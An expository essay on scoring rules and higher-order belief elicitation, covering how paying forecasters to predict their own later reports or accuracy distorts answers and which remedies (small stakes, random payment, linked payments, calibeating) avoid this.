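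A coherent respondent's credence in a single event like rain already determines the Brier score she expects, so the questioner doesn't need to ask for it. If she honestly reports p, she expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a report of 80%. If she predicts 0.34 instead, her two answers contradict each other. She may be thinking, "I feel 80% sure, but when I feel like this I am right only half the time." In that case, she should have reported a 50% chance of rain.

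A questioner can use the implied score to check a record. A forecaster who gives 100 claims 90% each expects a total Brier score of 9. If only 80 of the claims turn out true, her actual total is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 = 17, and the excess shows that she was overconfident. But the questioner shouldn't pay her for a close match between the two totals, because she could report 50% on every claim, which would make both totals exactly 25.

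With many questions, a forecast of the total score can also add information that the separate reports lack. The expected total is still the sum of the separate expectations, but the spread around it depends on whether the forecaster's errors tend to come together. Suppose she gives 90% to each of 20 claims about next year's economy. If the claims are unrelated, her total will probably be close to 1.8. If they all depend on avoiding a recession, it will be either 0.2 or 16.2. Her 20 reports are the same in both cases, so a client who needs to know about the risk has a good reason to ask for a forecast of the total.

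### Why standard rules can't simply be added

Both distortions have the same cause, which Chambers and Lambert describe in general terms. An honest report maximizes the expected score for the rain question. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, so a small change in the report barely lowers that score. The payment for the other question usually isn't at its peak there, so the same change can raise it roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

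The table gives the figures for the Ana who predicted 60% and now has a credence of 80%.

| Report | Extra cost on the rain question | Saving on the prediction | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.01 cents | 0.39 cents | 0.38 cents |
| 75% | 0.25 cents | 1.75 cents | 1.50 cents |
| 70% | 1.00 cents | 3.00 cents | 2.00 cents |
| 65% | 2.25 cents | 3.75 cents | 1.50 cents |
| 60% | 4.00 cents | 4.00 cents | 0 |

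The first percentage point saves her 39 times as much as it costs. Halving the step would roughly halve the saving but divide the cost by four. Mathematically, the cost is second-order and the saving is first-order, in a sense unrelated to second-order questions. The prediction of her own score works the same way. If her credence is 80%, lowering her report by one point costs her 0.01 cents on the rain and saves her about 0.38 cents on the prediction.

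Chambers and Lambert prove that no pair of rules avoids this problem when a respondent predicts her own later credence. Their result covers any scheme that pays the sum of two amounts, one that depends on her announced distribution and her later report, and another that depends on the later report and the outcome. Such a scheme, which they call stage-separated, can't make honesty the unique best choice at both stages, even for someone who is risk-neutral.

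For a question with two outcomes, the proof follows from Savage's construction. Suppose Ana announces a distribution F in the afternoon and reports r tonight. If tonight's report is to be honest after every announcement, the two payments together must form a proper score for rain for each F. The slope of that score's convex curve at r is the payment if it rains minus the payment if it stays dry. The payment that depends on F and r is the same in either weather, so it cancels. The curves for all announcements therefore have the same slope everywhere and can differ only by a constant.

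So Ana's announcement only sets the height of the curve, and the highest curve is best for her whatever she expects to learn by tonight. A student who expects to learn nothing from a test and one who expects to learn everything would make the same announcement, so the questioner couldn't tell them apart. The announcement can be informative only if it affects tonight's report, and then it distorts that report.

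Chambers and Lambert prove this for any finite number of outcomes and note that it extends to more than two stages. Since the argument concerns average payments, it also covers schemes that use random draws. It does not rule out schemes in which the announcement changes how the questioner scores the later report, which is how the payments that restore honesty work.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply when Ana predicts her own Brier score, because both payments then depend on the weather. But the questioner can calculate her prediction from an honest rain report instead of paying for it.

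### Beliefs about unknown chances

Suppose an urn contains either 40% or 80% red balls, and Ana considers the two equally likely. Her credence that a ball drawn from it will be red is 60%. Ben knows that a second urn contains exactly 60% red balls, so his credence for a draw from that urn is also 60%. Unlike Ben, Ana has a distribution over two possible chances of drawing red.

If someone can open the urn and count, Ana's distribution is about an ordinary fact, and a standard scoring rule can elicit it by paying her according to the count. Often no such check is possible. An investor may be unsure whether a new company has a 40% or an 80% chance of surviving, and seeing it survive or fail won't reveal which chance was right. In such cases, bets on a single outcome can't distinguish Ana from Ben if both maximise their expected payments. A ticket that pays €1 for red is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5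 × 80, or 60 cents, to Ana, and 60 cents to Ben. Any other bet on one draw also has the same value to both.

Bose and Daripa (2017), in *Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs*, get round this by working with people who do mind not knowing the chances. Daniel Ellsberg drew attention in 1961 to such people, who prefer a bet on an urn with known contents to a similar bet on an urn with unknown contents. Suppose Ana values a ticket by averaging the square roots of its possible winning chances and squaring the result. The red ticket is then worth 58.3 cents to her, and a ticket that pays on any other colour is worth 37.3 cents. The two values add up to less than €1, although one of the tickets is sure to pay. Someone certain of a 58.3% chance of red would value the tickets at 58.3 and 41.7 cents, so a questioner who sees both prices can tell the two people apart.

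Bose and Daripa's method changes the prizes slightly and uses the resulting change in the sure amount that the person considers as good as the bet. Changing the prizes in two different ways combines the possible chances and their weights in two different ways, which is enough to separate them. The questioner must also elicit how strongly the person dislikes unknown chances and how she values money. The method works only if she dislikes unknown chances, so it couldn't recover the distribution of someone who was indifferent between the two urns.

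Karni (2018), in *A Mechanism for Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs and the Inclination to Choose*, also considers people who have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. He presents his mechanism as measuring how inclined such a person is to choose one alternative over another. Someone who wavers between 40% and 80% might buy a 60-cent ticket once and refuse it another time, and the weights she gives to the probabilities would describe how often she would do each.

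Chambers and Lambert object to how he pays for the answer. They describe the payment as the sum of a Matheson–Winkler score for the stated distribution and a quadratic score for the probability the person reports later. Manski and Neri could use a similar structure because they asked one player about another. When both answers come from the same person, the scheme is stage-separated, and she would manipulate her later report to match her earlier distribution.

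Chambers and Lambert also report Karni's defence, which is that the structure is useful for people who don't behave as the standard model assumes. The objection is strongest for a respondent who remembers, when she makes the later report, that it will also settle her earlier one. Someone who states whatever probability comes to mind wouldn't exploit the link. But the payments give her a reason to start exploiting it, and the questioner can't tell from her answers whether she has. Chambers and Lambert also offer a more generous reading, that Karni's results show a respondent's reports coming closer to her beliefs as the payment for the later report grows relative to the payment for the distribution. This agrees with their own argument, since the cost of a small lie then rises while the gain stays the same.

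### Betting on one's total error

Ozzie Gooen, who has written several proposals for forecasting systems, suggests that professional forecasters should also forecast their own accuracy. In his example, a forecaster called Sophia answers a bundle of questions for a client and adds that she is 90% sure her total logarithmic score will be between −5 and −12. This gives the client some idea of how much to rely on her.

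Sophia benefits from promising a good score, so Gooen suggested that forecasters could back their promises with money. Sophia might offer anyone an even bet of $1,000 that her total error will be below the 65th percentile of the errors she predicted. If she predicted honestly, she has a 65% chance of winning and expects to gain $300. People who think she is overconfident have a reason to take the other side.

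Another participant objected that the bet distorts the incentives for the forecasts. Sophia's total payment is the score for her forecasts plus the result of a bet on that score, and this sum is not a proper scoring rule. Gooen agreed. For instance, if the bundle contains 16 questions, Sophia can report 50% on all of them and guarantee a total score of −11.1, safely inside her range.

She can also wait to see how the bet is going. Suppose for simplicity that the bet is on her total Brier score, and that the client deducts $100 from her fee for each point. One question is left, and Sophia's credence is 80%. An honest report will add 0.04 to her total if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

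If she can add up to 0.30 and still win the bet, an honest report gives her an 80% chance of winning. A report of 54% would add 0.21 if the event happened and 0.29 if it didn't, so she would be sure to win. That raises her expected winnings by $400 and lowers her expected fee by about $7. If she can add only 0.02, an honest report would lose the bet whatever happens. A report of 90% would add 0.01 if the event happened, which gives her an 80% chance of winning. That raises her expected winnings by $1,600 and lowers her expected fee by $1. A bet on a threshold can therefore push reports away from 50% as well as towards it, and a client who doesn't know how close Sophia is to the threshold can't tell which has happened.

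The participant who raised the objection suggested that the client choose at random between paying for the forecasts and settling the bet. This is a good remedy for hedging, but it doesn't remove Sophia's incentive to misreport. A coin toss halves both what she can expect to gain on the bet by misreporting, from $400 to $200, and what she can expect to lose on the forecasts, from $7 to $3.50, so misreporting is just as attractive as before.

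Gooen's discussion also includes an arrangement that avoids the problem, in which a forecaster the client already trusts predicts how far the others will miss their promised scores. Suppose three firms promise total scores of −20, −12 and −15. If the trusted forecaster expects them to fall short by 2, 9 and 3 points, the adjusted scores are −22, −21 and −18, and the client should hire the third firm, although the second promised the best score. The client can pay for the adjustments with a standard scoring rule, because the trusted forecaster is predicting the firms' accuracy rather than their own and doesn't control the firms' answers. The arrangement fails if the forecaster and a firm collude, a danger Gooen mentions.

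In a later proposal, Gooen calls forecasts about other forecasts "higher-order" and compares them to financial derivatives. Examples include what a prediction market will show in a month and how many forecasts a question will attract. Many of these questions are about what other people will do, but the bettor can often take part too. Someone who has bet that a question will attract at least 50 forecasts can submit the fiftieth herself. Someone who has bet $1,000 that a market will be at 60% or higher on Friday can buy shares to raise the price if it is at 59% on Thursday night. A small purchase might be enough in a market with few traders, but in a busy one, other traders would sell to her and push the price back down at her expense.

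## Smaller stakes and linked payments as remedies

A questioner who wants Ana to make a forecast and to predict what that forecast will be can pay her much less for the prediction, so that Ana gains little by distorting the forecast. The relative stake, w, is the size of the payment for the prediction (the second-order payment) divided by that of the payment for the forecast (the first-order payment). When Ana predicted that she would report 60% and then came to believe 80%, the two payments were equally large, so w was 1.

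### How far a small stake moves a report

If Ana predicted m and now has credence p, the part of her expected loss that depends on her report r is

(r − p)² + w(r − m)²,

which is smallest at r = (p + wm)/(1 + w). Her best report is an average of her credence and her earlier prediction, and the prediction counts for less as w falls. The table gives her best report for p = 0.8 and m = 0.6, along with figures for a different kind of bet, which pays a fixed amount if her report reaches a threshold.

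| Relative stake | Best report | Net gain from misreporting | Furthest a threshold bet can move a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2 cents | 100 points |
| 0.1 | 78.2% | 0.036 cents | 32 points |
| 0.01 | 79.8% | 0.0004 cents | 10 points |

The distortion shrinks roughly in proportion to w, but it remains at any positive stake because a small enough misreport still saves Ana more than it costs her. Her gain from misreporting shrinks faster, roughly with the square of w. At a stake of 0.01, she would misreport only if she cared about gaining a few ten-thousandths of a cent.

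Small stakes work about as well when Ana predicts her own Brier score. If her credence is p and the stake is w, her best report is 0.5 + (p − 0.5)/[1 + 4wp(1 − p)]. With a credence of 80%, she reports 68% at a stake of 1, 78.2% at 0.1 and 79.8% at 0.01.

Smaller stakes also help when the questioner asks for a whole distribution. With equal stakes, Ana did best by claiming to be certain that she would report 60% and then reporting it. At a stake of 0.01, she would lose about 0.10 cents on average by claiming certainty and about 0.07 cents by stating the distribution she really expects, so she no longer benefits from the false claim.

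Shrinking the stake works less well for threshold bets. Suppose Ana wins w euros if she reports at least 75% tonight. If her credence p is lower, raising her report to 75% costs her (0.75 − p)², so she gains whenever p is within √w of the threshold. With a stake of 0.01 and a credence of 67%, she pays 0.64 cents to win 1 cent. To keep the distortion below one percentage point, the questioner would have to cut the stake to 0.0001, whereas a stake of 0.01 is enough with the squared penalty.

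The questioner can soften the bet by drawing the threshold at random after Ana reports. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, each percentage point she adds to her report raises her chance of winning by one percentage point, and her best report is p + w/2, capped at 100%. A stake of 0.01 then raises her best report by half a percentage point.

A payment that looks small can still be large compared with what the respondent expects to earn from the main task. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, give an example from a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund. In one part, subjects were paid for solving sums only if they had the highest score in a group of four, and could earn a bonus by guessing their own rank. Someone who thinks she has almost no chance of coming first gives up very little by doing badly on purpose, and she can then earn the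 bonus by guessing that she came last.

### What small stakes cost

The questioner may want to add another level of prediction. Suppose that on Monday Ana predicts what she will say on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she predicts what she will report about the rain on Wednesday. If Tuesday's prediction has a stake of w, Monday's should have a stake of w². With w = 0.1, Tuesday's prediction then moves about a tenth of the way towards Monday's. If both predictions had a stake of 0.1, Tuesday's would move slightly more than halfway.

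The payments soon become too small to matter. If the rain question pays up to €1 and w is 0.01, an answer 10 points away from the best one costs Ana 1 cent on Wednesday's question, a hundredth of a cent on Tuesday's and a ten-thousandth of a cent on Monday's. The distortion depends only on the ratios between the payments, so the questioner could multiply them all by the same number. But for a 10-point error on Monday to cost 1 cent, the rain question would have to pay up to €10,000, and risk aversion could then distort her answer to it.

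Blanco and colleagues' objection that small payments discourage careful answers applies here too. The coin-flipping model of Neyman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. When flips are very cheap, cutting the payment to a hundredth of its original size only triples the expert's average error. But the first flip is then worth just 0.03 cents to her, so she won't flip at all if a flip costs more than that.

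### Why paying one question at random does not help

Suppose the questioner pays for the rain question with probability α and for the prediction otherwise. The part of Ana's expected loss that she can influence is now

α(r − p)² + (1 − α)w(r − m)².

This is the same weighted sum as before, with a relative stake of w(1 − α)/α. A fair coin leaves the stake unchanged, so if Ana would have reported 70% before, she still does. A draw that picks the rain question 99 times in 100 reduces the stake to about a hundredth of w, which has the same effect as paying a hundredth as much for the prediction. The draw might hold her attention better than the smaller payment, because she could still win or lose the full amount on the prediction, but her average incentive is no stronger.

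Random payment stops hedging because Ana never receives both payments, but manipulation can work even if she receives only one. Her report tonight determines what she would get under either result of the draw, and she chooses it before she knows the result.

Telling her the result earlier would make things worse. If she learned this evening that only the prediction would count, she would repeat it. In the afternoon, she would already know that she could make any prediction come true whenever it was paid, so she would have no reason to predict honestly.

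Pęski and Stewart note that this doesn't contradict Azrieli and colleagues' theorem in favour of random payment. That theorem covers tasks fixed in advance. A question about Ana's own answer is a different task depending on which answer she gives, so Pęski and Stewart conclude that random selection isn't sufficient.

### Questions that reward a good first answer

The draw can work if the payment for the second question also rewards a good answer to the first. In the earlier quiz question about the capital of Australia, suppose Ana thinks Canberra is 40% likely, is certain the answer isn't Paris, and is paid separately for her answer and her confidence in it.

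If the confidence question uses the quadratic rule with a maximum of €1, she expects 76 cents from answering "Canberra" with 40% confidence and is certain to get €1 from answering "Paris" with 0% confidence. Answering "Paris" gains her 24 cents but gives up a 40% chance of the quiz prize, so she should do it if the prize is less than 60 cents. If the questioner uses the random-price bet instead, someone whose answer has a chance q of being right expects (1 + q²)/2 euros. That is 58 cents for "Canberra" and 50 cents for "Paris", so answering "Canberra" gives her a higher expected payment on both questions.

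The random-price bet pays half the quadratic score plus half of x. The half of x did not affect Ana's incentives when x depended only on the weather. In the quiz, x is 1 if her own answer is right, so the half of x pays her for a correct answer.

Pęski and Stewart work out when a questioner can pay someone to answer a question about her choice without distorting that choice. This is always possible for what they call aligned questions, such as how much she expects to earn from her choice, or how much she would pay to exchange it for the one that turns out best. They also prove that, for some common kinds of task, it is possible only for aligned questions.

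Smaller stakes do not fully solve the problem when respondents are asked how likely their test score is to exceed a cutoff. In one example, a test asks the same question four times, with four possible answers. A respondent who gives her favourite answer each time maximises her expected score, but she may get everything wrong. If she gives four different answers, she will get exactly one right, so she can state with certainty that her score will be above zero. Smaller stakes on the prediction deter someone who strongly favours one answer from spreading her guesses. But a person who gives her favourite a 26% chance loses only 0.04 correct answers on average by spreading them, and raises her chance of scoring above zero from 26% to 100%. However small the stakes, some respondents will be close enough to indifferent between the answers to spread their guesses.

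In another of their examples, small stakes remove the distortion completely. Suppose a test has two halves, and the questioner asks how much better the respondent expects to do in the second. She can increase her improvement by failing the first half deliberately. But each correct answer she throws away changes the improvement by only one, so her gain is at most a fixed multiple of what she loses on the test. Let R be the prize for a perfect test, R′ the prize in the random-price bet, and α the probability that the test is the part that pays. Pęski and Stewart show that she has no reason to fail on purpose as long as

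αR ≥ (1 − α)R′.

Suppose each half of the test has one question, and her chances of answering correctly are 60% and 90%. If a fair coin decides whether the test or the bet pays, and both prizes are €1, failing the first question on purpose costs her 15 cents on the test and gains her 12 cents on the bet, on average. If the bet's prize were €2, she would gain 24 cents on the bet, so she would do better to fail the question.

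Economists have recently begun to measure "cognitive uncertainty" by asking people how likely their answer is to be within some distance of the correct one. Pęski and Stewart prove that this question also fails in a typical experiment, where subjects estimate a probability that the experimenter knows. They recommend asking for the expected loss in payoff instead.

A similar payment can elicit a forecaster's expected error. Suppose Ana forecasts tomorrow's temperature and also states the squared error she expects, say 4. The questioner draws a number between 0 and 25. If the number is below 4, Ana loses that many cents. Otherwise she loses her actual squared error in cents. If she overstates or understates the error she expects, she sometimes takes the loss she expects to be larger. Her temperature forecast affects her payment only when she is charged for the actual error, so she wants that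 error to be as small as possible and gains nothing by making it predictable. Chambers and Lambert use this payment at each of several dates for forecasts with bell-shaped uncertainty.

### Paying for a choice that Ana will make later

None of this reveals what Ana expects to believe tonight. To elicit that without distortion, Chambers and Lambert begin with the value of information. In their example, a student thinks she has a 50% chance of passing a test. Before taking it, she chooses between $6 for sure and a menu she can use afterward. The menu offers a choice between a ticket that pays $10 if she passed and one that pays $10 if she failed.

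If she expects to learn nothing about her result from taking the test, the menu is worth $5 to her, so she takes the $6. If she expects to know her result, she will pick the winning ticket, so the menu is worth $10. If she expects to end up either 70% or 30% confident, the menu is worth $7. Her choice reveals something about what she expects to learn, although her current credence is 50% in all three cases.

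One choice reveals only whether the menu is worth more than $6. Chambers and Lambert first extend the idea to a student who will learn everything with probability α and otherwise nothing. (This α is unrelated to the odds of the draw above.) If her current credence is p, she expects a later quadratic score of 1 − (1 − α)p(1 − p), which for p = 0.5 rises from 0.75 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. The experimenter draws a random sum and gives her either that sum or the score, whichever is worth more according to her stated α and p. She also receives a quadratic score for her first credence, which makes her report p honestly.

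This protocol is too coarse for anyone who might gain only partial information. A student who expects their credence to move to either 25% or 75% has the same expected later score, 0.8125, as one with a 25% chance of learning everything.

Their second protocol can tell these students apart. For Ana's rain forecast it has four steps.

1. In the afternoon, Ana states a distribution for her credence tonight.
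2. The questioner draws two numbers, A and B, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. From her distribution, the questioner calculates what it would be worth to her to choose tonight between B euros and a ticket that pays €1 if it rains.
3. If A is at least as large as this value, Ana gets A euros and the procedure ends.
4. Otherwise, she makes the choice tonight, after seeing the evening forecast.

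Tonight she will take the ticket if her credence P is above B and the cash if it is below, so the choice will be worth max(B, P), the larger of the two. In the afternoon, the choice is worth the average of max(B, P) over her distribution for P.

Suppose two people both give rain a 50% chance, and the questioner draws B = 0.5. The first expects to learn nothing more about whether it will rain, so the later choice between the ticket and 50 cents is worth 50 cents to her. The second expects to find out for certain before choosing. She has a 50% chance of taking the ticket and winning €1, and otherwise she will take the 50 cents, so the choice is worth 75 cents to her. If A is 0.6, the first should get 60 cents now and the second should wait, which is what happens if both are honest. Either would lose by misreporting what she expects to learn. The first would give up 60 cents for a choice worth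 50, and the second would get 60 cents instead of a choice worth 75.

The next table gives the average payment in cents over all values of A and B.

| What she expects | Says she will learn nothing | Says she will learn everything |
|---|---|---|
| To learn nothing | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| To learn everything | 78.1 | 79.2 |

The draws must cover many values of B because each one tests a different part of the distribution. Raising B by a cent raises the value of the later choice by a cent times the probability that Ana will take the cash, which is the probability that her credence will be below B. Two different distributions therefore give the choice different values over some range of B, and lying about her distribution loses her money whenever B is drawn from that range.

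### Why tonight's report stays honest

So far the questioner learns only which option Ana takes tonight. To get her credence as a number, the questioner asks her to report it, then gives her the ticket if her report is above B and the cash if it isn't. The questioner has to hide A and B until she has given both answers, because if she knew that B was 0.2, any report above 20% would get her the same ticket.

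The afternoon's distribution affects only how likely tonight's choice is to count, and the questioner never pays her for matching tonight's report to it. For each value of B, the probability that tonight's choice counts equals the value the questioner calculated for the later choice. Tonight's report therefore earns her a set of small bets, as under any proper rule, and her afternoon answer sets their sizes. Since every bet has a nonzero size, except possibly the one at B = 0, an honest report tonight is her only best choice, even if she lied in the afternoon.

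In the earlier example, Ana was certain she would report 60% and now has a credence of 80%. With separate, equal payments, she gained 2 cents by reporting 70%. Under the protocol, that report gives her the wrong option whenever B is between 0.7 and 0.8 and the choice counts, so she loses about 0.4 cents on average with no offsetting gain. Chambers and Lambert's impossibility argument doesn't apply here, because the payment isn't a sum of two amounts that each leave out either the weather or her afternoon answer.

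The questioner can also replace the draws with their average and pay in instalments. In the example with a 50% chance of rain, someone who says she will learn nothing gets 29.2 cents at once. Someone who says she will learn everything gets only 20.8 cents, but her later bets are larger. The larger bets are worth 7.3 cents more to a person who will learn nothing and 9.4 cents more to one who will learn everything, so only the second person gains by giving up 8.3 cents to get them.

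### What the protocol demands

Chambers and Lambert assume that Ana is risk-neutral, or that the questioner pays her in chances of winning a fixed prize. She must also have definite probabilities, anticipate what she might learn, and care about nothing in the experiment except the payment. The questioner must eventually observe whether it rains.

Ana doesn't have to calculate anything if she believes that honesty is in her interest, but she must still state a whole distribution. Chambers and Lambert suggest letting respondents pick a shape from a set, adjust it with sliders, or give probabilities for a few ranges. If every cumulative probability she states is within 10 points of the right one, she loses at most half a cent out of €1. The method therefore tolerates rough answers, but it also gives her little reason to be precise. In the table above, even confusing "nothing" with "everything"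 costs only about a cent.

*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 subjects in Santa Barbara that used a much simpler linked question. Subjects first stated a probability, then chose between staying with that report and taking an equivalent gamble with known odds. The choice is easy to understand and measures how far people trust their own number, but it doesn't reveal what they expect to learn. And if Ana treats her 70% exactly like a known 70% chance, the payment gives her no reason to prefer either option.

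Going up a level also requires more than repeating the procedure. Suppose the questioner asks Ana on Monday what she thinks she will expect on Tuesday about her credence on Wednesday. The obvious extension is to draw a third number and add another choice between stopping and continuing. Chambers and Lambert construct two different Monday beliefs for which every decision in this procedure is worth the same, so a person who holds one loses nothing by announcing the other. They fix this by replacing the single cash amount in the last choice with a random mixture of several amounts. For a person who considers at most K different Tuesday beliefs possible, 2K² amounts are enough, or 18 when K is 3.

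### Other people and outcomes that Ana cannot alter

A simpler remedy is to ask someone else. If Ben predicts Ana's report tonight and Ana answers only the rain question, neither can gain by misreporting unless they share the money. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) divides a group in this way. The questioner pays some members according to how closely they predict the group's average belief. The questioner then uses the answers to infer the true state of affairs, which may not be directly observable, and pays the other members according to how well their own beliefs fit it. The predictors gain nothing directly by misreporting a first-order belief. But Ben's answer shows what he expects Ana to say, and she may know much better than he does what could change her mind.

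Alternatively, the questioner can keep asking Ana but settle every payment on the weather. This afternoon and again tonight, she states her probability of rain, and each report earns a separate quadratic score. Pruss (2026) proves in *Forward-looking scoring rules* that the sum of such scores over a fixed series of dates is proper if the person updates by Bayes' rule. He leaves open whether this holds when the number of dates is random. After many days, the questioner can see how far the evening forecast usually moves Ana, but not how far she expected it to move her.

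*How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) develops a general method for questions about a choice, the Counterfactual Scoring Rule. It can elicit any single quantity about the respondent's own action by adding questions whose answers don't depend on that action. In the test that repeats one question four times, for instance, the questioner could ask how likely each of the four possible answers is to be correct, then use these probabilities and the respondent's answers to calculate her chance of scoring above zero. A seminar abstract on the same method, *The Counterfactual Scoring Rule* (2026), describes how to find the smallest number of extra questions needed. If that number is large, the respondent may tire.

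| Remedy | Stops hedging between questions? | Stops manipulation? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller stakes | No; the answer with the smaller payment can still serve as insurance | No, but reduces it, least of all with threshold bets | Little reason to answer the second question carefully |
| Paying one question at random | Yes | No | Weaker incentives unless the payments rise |
| Linked payments | Yes, if paid in chances of a single prize | Yes | Ana must state a whole distribution and trust the questioner |
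| Asking a different person | Yes, if each person answers one question | Yes, unless they collude | Doesn't show what Ana expects of herself |
| Settling on outcomes she cannot alter | No | Yes | The questioner must infer the second-order answer or ask more questions |

The questioner could also surprise Ana with the second question after she has answered the first. This prevents her from planning a manipulation, but it can't work when she is asked to predict her later report, because she must make the prediction first. Pęski and Stewart doubt that it would work in repeated experiments, where subjects soon learn what is coming. They also consider the design misleading if it relies on subjects believing that they can maximise their earnings by treating the first task in isolation.

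Paying for one report chosen at random stops hedging, and scoring reports against the actual weather stops manipulation, so the questioner can do both. Suppose Ana reports her probability of rain twice, once in the afternoon and once at night. A coin flip decides which report counts, and her quadratic score for that report is her chance of winning a prize. If she wants the best chance of winning and has no other stake in the weather, both reports should be honest.

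## Calibration measured over a sequence of forecasts

Most of the payment rules discussed so far score one answer at a time. A questioner can't reward calibration that way, because calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. If Ana is paid for a well-calibrated record, her best answer today depends on what she said last week and how it turned out.

### Repairing a bad record

In the earlier case, Ana gave ten claims 70% and only five came true. Her reports implied seven true claims, so the gap in her 70% group is 2. She now faces two claims that she knows are true. If she honestly gives them 100%, the gap stays at 2. If she gives them 70%, her reports imply 8.4 true claims and seven come true. This cuts the gap to 1.4 but raises her total Brier penalty by 2 × 0.3², or 0.18.

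If the questioner sets her penalty as the total Brier penalty plus c times the gap, the false reports add 0.18 to the first part and reduce the second by 0.6c. Misreporting therefore lowers her penalty whenever c is above 0.3. Under the Brier score alone, today's answer can't change her ten old penalties, so her past gives her no reason to lie. But the gap is an absolute value, so another error can shrink or widen it, depending on the direction of her earlier errors. For example, if nine of the ten claims had come true, she would want to give 70% to claims she knew were false.

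Expected calibration error (ECE), the most widely used measure, adds up the gaps in all the groups and divides by the number of forecasts. Ana's ECE is 0.17 (2/12) if she is honest and 0.12 if she isn't.

A forecaster can also lower her expected calibration error (ECE) without seeing any outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who knows the true probability of every claim in a batch, where the probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If she reports them honestly, each claim forms its own group, so a claim given 60% has an error of either 40 or 60 points, and her ECE averages about 0.48. If she says 50% every time, all the claims fall into one group, and with 100 claims her ECE averages only about 0.04.

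### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a suitable randomized forecasting procedure achieves calibration in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

The forecaster has to randomise to guarantee calibration. Otherwise an opponent who controlled the weather could predict each forecast, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Among days given the same forecast, the frequency of rain would then differ from that forecast by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster draws her number at random, the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the draw.

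A simple procedure of this kind uses only forecasts that are multiples of 10%. Suppose it has rained on 64% of the days when the forecaster said 60%, and on 68% of the days when the forecaster said 70%. The 60% forecasts were then 4 points too low on average, and the 70% forecasts were 2 points too high. For the next forecast, the forecaster chooses at random between the two in inverse proportion to these errors, saying 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3.

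This works because the opponent gains nothing by choosing rain over dry weather, or the reverse. The effect on each group is measured by multiplying its error by the amount the new day adds to it or takes away. If it rains, the 60% group gets worse by ⅓ × 4 × 0.4 = 0.53 on average, and the 70% group improves by ⅔ × 2 × 0.3 = 0.40. If it stays dry, the 60% group improves by 0.80 and the 70% group gets worse by 0.93. The net worsening is 0.13 either way. It is proportional to the distance between neighbouring forecasts, so a finer grid shrinks it.

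If some group is exactly right or still empty, the forecaster uses that group's number. Otherwise, she can always find such a pair. It can't have rained less often than forecast in the 0% group or more often than forecast in the 100% group, so somewhere from 0% to 100%, a group where it rained too often must be followed by one where it rained too rarely.

Foster and Vohra's method limits the total gap over T forecasts to the order of T^(2/3). The guaranteed average gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many forecasts. Over a long record, a forecaster can produce a good calibration chart by randomizing forecasts this way, without knowing anything about the subject.

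### Calibeating

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that expertise should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. In their example, it rains on odd days and not on even days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, and another always gives 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0 and the second has 1/4.

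Another forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. She separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly, but her probabilities are wrong, and her Brier score of 1/16 comes entirely from poor calibration. Anyone who hears her forecasts can improve them by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she gave the same number. From day 3 onwards, the corrected forecasts are 100% on odd days and 0% on even days.

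Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". They prove that, in the long run, the corrected forecasts' Brier score is lower than the original's by at least the original's calibration error. This holds for any weather and any forecaster, even if the frequencies never converge. The corrected forecasts needn't be calibrated, but a randomised version of the method gives forecasts that are.

The correction helps people who use forecasts, but it would be a poor basis for paying Ana. If the questioner scored her corrected forecasts, she could say 30% whenever she meant 70% and 70% whenever she meant 30%, and the correction would undo the swap.

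*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025; revised June 2026) extends the theory from the Brier score to all bounded proper scoring rules, which excludes the logarithmic rule. Forecasts that are calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under these rules, because each rule's penalty for miscalibration is at most a multiple of the square root of the Brier penalty, and so vanishes when the Brier penalty does.

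Calibeating under one proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibeating under another, because the rules can disagree about which of two calibrated forecasters sorts the days better. Suppose half of all days are wet. One calibrated forecaster always says 20% or 80%. Another is certain and right on 38% of days, and says 50% on the rest. Their average Brier penalties are 0.160 and 0.155, so the second does better. Their average spherical penalties are 0.175 and 0.182, so the first does better.

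Foster and Hart avoid this problem by grouping days by both the original forecast and the new one. A randomised procedure that calibeats this finer grouping does so for every bounded proper rule at once. The simple correction by past frequencies also works for all proper rules whose penalties change smoothly enough with the report.

They also show how calibration helps someone make decisions. If a person always takes the action that looks best given the forecast, her "regret" is the amount she could have gained by choosing the best single action for all the days with the same forecast. The forecasts are calibrated if and only if her average regret goes to zero for every bounded set of payoffs.

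### Can a calibration measure reward honesty?

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, consider a forecaster who knows the true probability of each event, given everything that has happened so far. They define a measure as (α, β)-truthful if, whatever the process that generates the events,

honest forecaster's expected penalty ≤ α × (lowest expected penalty of any strategy) + β.

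A perfectly truthful measure is (1, 0)-truthful. A measure that gave everyone a penalty of zero would qualify, so a measure must also be complete and sound. It is complete if the average penalty for honestly forecasting a repeated coin toss shrinks to zero, and sound if the average penalty for someone who keeps giving the wrong probability does not shrink to zero.

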